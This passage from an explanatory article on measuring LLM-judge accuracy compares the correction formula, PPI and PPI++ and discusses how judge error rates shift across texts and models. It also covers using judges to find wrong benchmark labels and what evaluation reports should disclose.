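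However, the human labels in a random sample also provide an estimate on their own. If 190 of the 200 claims are good, the estimate is 95% with a margin of error of about 3 points, much smaller than the margin after correcting the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that when half the items are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to beat simply counting the labels. When 95% are good, it must be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

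### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the labels differently. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the texts and adds the difference between the human and judge pass rates on the labelled sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human pass rate instead:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other texts − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

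PPI++ weights the judge's results by a number λ. When λ is 0, the estimate does not use the judge, and when λ is 1, it is the same as the PPI estimate. PPI++ sets λ to the value that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

The table compares the methods on the story example, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 other claims that only the judge has checked.

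| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.5 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points |

The 10,000 verdicts from this judge add only about as much information as 25 extra human labels. A more accurate judge adds more. For example, with GPT-5's error rates on VeriGray, PPI++ would make 200 human labels about as informative as 340.

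In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI gives narrower intervals than the correction formula in large samples, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the correction formula, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels, but the usual formula for a percentage would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide from those labels alone. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision.

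PPI and PPI++ require a random labelled sample, so labelling only the claims the judge flagged would bias the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites newer versions that let researchers choose what to label next based on earlier results.

Sometimes the aim is to show that a system's error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of items the judge flags. If the error limit is 5%, and a judge flags 90% of bad items and 5% of good ones, it would flag 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of the items from a system exactly at the limit. The test then subtracts a margin from this figure to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

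That margin can make good systems fail. With 10,000 judged items and labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, a system passes at the usual 5% significance level only if the judge flags fewer than 5.8% of its items. The judge would flag 5% of even a perfect system's items, so a system would need a true error rate of about 1% to have a 50% chance of passing. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a true rate of about 4.4% would be enough. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments on toxic and unsafe text. PPI-based tests were better at recognising good systems, but didn't provide separate estimates of the judge's error rates.

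### Error rates measured on other texts

Labelling is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge once and reuse the results. Suppose that the judge in the story example is less prone to false alarms on news and passes 95% of good claims there. If a researcher uses that value of q1 to correct the verdicts on stories, the formula gives

(0.715 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.665 / 0.90 = 74%

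when the true share is still 95%. The correction has barely changed the judge's own figure of 71.5%, and nothing about the result looks suspicious. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If 95% of the news claims were good, the judge would pass 90.5% of them, and correcting that with the value of q1 from stories would give 122%.

The correction formula does work when the labelled sample differs only in its share of bad items. Suppose half of the labelled story claims are bad. The judge passes 40% of that sample and people pass 50%, so PPI adds ten points, raising 71.5% to 81.5%. The correction formula still gives 95%, because q0 and q1 haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, as benchmarks often contain more errors than ordinary texts. But they acknowledge that length or style may affect the judge, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short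 and long texts.

The two error rates change between kinds of text. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims differed by more than 20 points on 7 of 14 datasets. On one set of dialogue summaries, it underestimated a system's share of unsupported claims by as much as 12.9 points. When a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, it underestimated the share of failed summaries by as much as 29.8 points. On RAGTruth, it overestimated the systems' error rates. Someone using this judge on a new kind of text couldn't know in advance whether it would overestimate or underestimate them.

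A judge's error rates can also differ between systems that write about the same subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade answers to exam questions, which tests correctness rather than agreement with a source. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

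The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points. In mathematics, the judge's J didn't differ detectably between the two models, yet using shared error rates still produced a false gap of 8.9 points between models that were almost equally accurate.

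A few labels from the task being judged may help more than a larger set from another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied judges that state the probability that an answer is correct, and tried to make those probabilities more accurate across eight kinds of task. Adjustments fitted on 16 labels from the new task made them worse in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for adjustments fitted on another task. The two figures come from different methods of adjustment, and most of the judges were small, so the exact gap means little. Afrin and Shihab also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee accurate probabilities on a new task if it has only unlabelled examples from that task, however many labels it has from another.

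Correcting groups of texts separately has the same limit. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes such a method and warns that it may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

### Using judges to find errors in the labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so a corrected share can only be as accurate as the labels. The labels depend on who does the labelling, especially for stories, and can miss real errors, as in *Eval-Pair Matrix*.

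Seo and colleagues collected items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used judges to choose which ones to review by hand. Four models first checked every item, and at least one disagreed with the official label on about 40%. GPT-4o-mini then assessed the models' reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness, using a separate prompt for each. The 344 items that passed all three checks went to human reviewers.

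Two of the researchers read each item along with a model's reasoning and decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. If both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, they counted the label as wrong. After a second round to correct their own mistakes, they had found 117 wrong labels in addition to the ambiguous items. In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. In total, about 16% of the collection was mislabelled or ambiguous. That figure doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had filtered and rebalanced them.

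Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine judges. MiniCheck, a small trained detector, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 and two other reasoning models each moved up one place, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first.

This method is partly circular, because reviewers only saw items on which a model had disputed the label. Every correction therefore favoured at least one of the four models, and probably other models that make similar judgments. If all four models shared an annotator's mistake, the wrong label stayed in the benchmark. Seeing a model's reasoning may also have persuaded reviewers to accept its judgment. Seo and colleagues removed the most direct advantage by leaving the four models out of the ranking, but they still ranked closely related models such as o1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

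Scored by the original labels, o1 did worse on the ambiguous items than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect that this is because the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. But the way the items were selected may also explain the result. They were in the set because strong models had rejected their labels, so another strong model was likely to score badly on them.

The way researchers look for errors can also change how strict the labels become. Most of Seo and colleagues' corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest errors in supposedly consistent summaries, so their corrections could only change labels from supported to unsupported.

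A random check of the undisputed items would help show how many wrong labels the models had missed. The reviewers should not see any model's reasoning. If they checked 150 of the 1,405 items that Seo and colleagues didn't review and found no wrong labels, the error rate among those items would probably be below 2%.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to repeat the check and decide whether the judge's error rates apply. Under Fiedler's checklist, researchers state whether and how they corrected the results, and whether the systems they compared shared one set of labels. They also report both error rates with intervals and describe the uncertainty that the intervals cover. Readers also need to know the kind of text, the judge's exact version, the full prompt and the number of runs, since verdicts can flip between runs.

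A disclosure for the story example might look like this, with invented details:

> We checked 10,000 claims from model-written summaries of amateur short stories. The judge was [model and dated version] at temperature zero, with a majority vote over three runs. The appendix contains the full prompt, which allows inference but not outside facts. The judge passed 71.5% of the claims. Two people labelled a random 200 of these claims without seeing the verdicts, and discussed any disagreements. The judge passed 143 of the 190 claims they found supported (75%) and flagged 9 of the 10 they found unsupported (90%). From their labels alone, we estimate that 95% of the 10,000 claims are supported, with a 95% interval from 91% to 97%.

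The counts matter as much as the percentages because readers can see from them that the 90% is based on only ten claims and could easily be too high. A report that compares several systems should give these counts for each one.

If the developers switch to another judge, they can run it on the same 200 claims and measure its error rates without new labels. If they start checking news articles, or summaries written by a different model, they should label a new sample.
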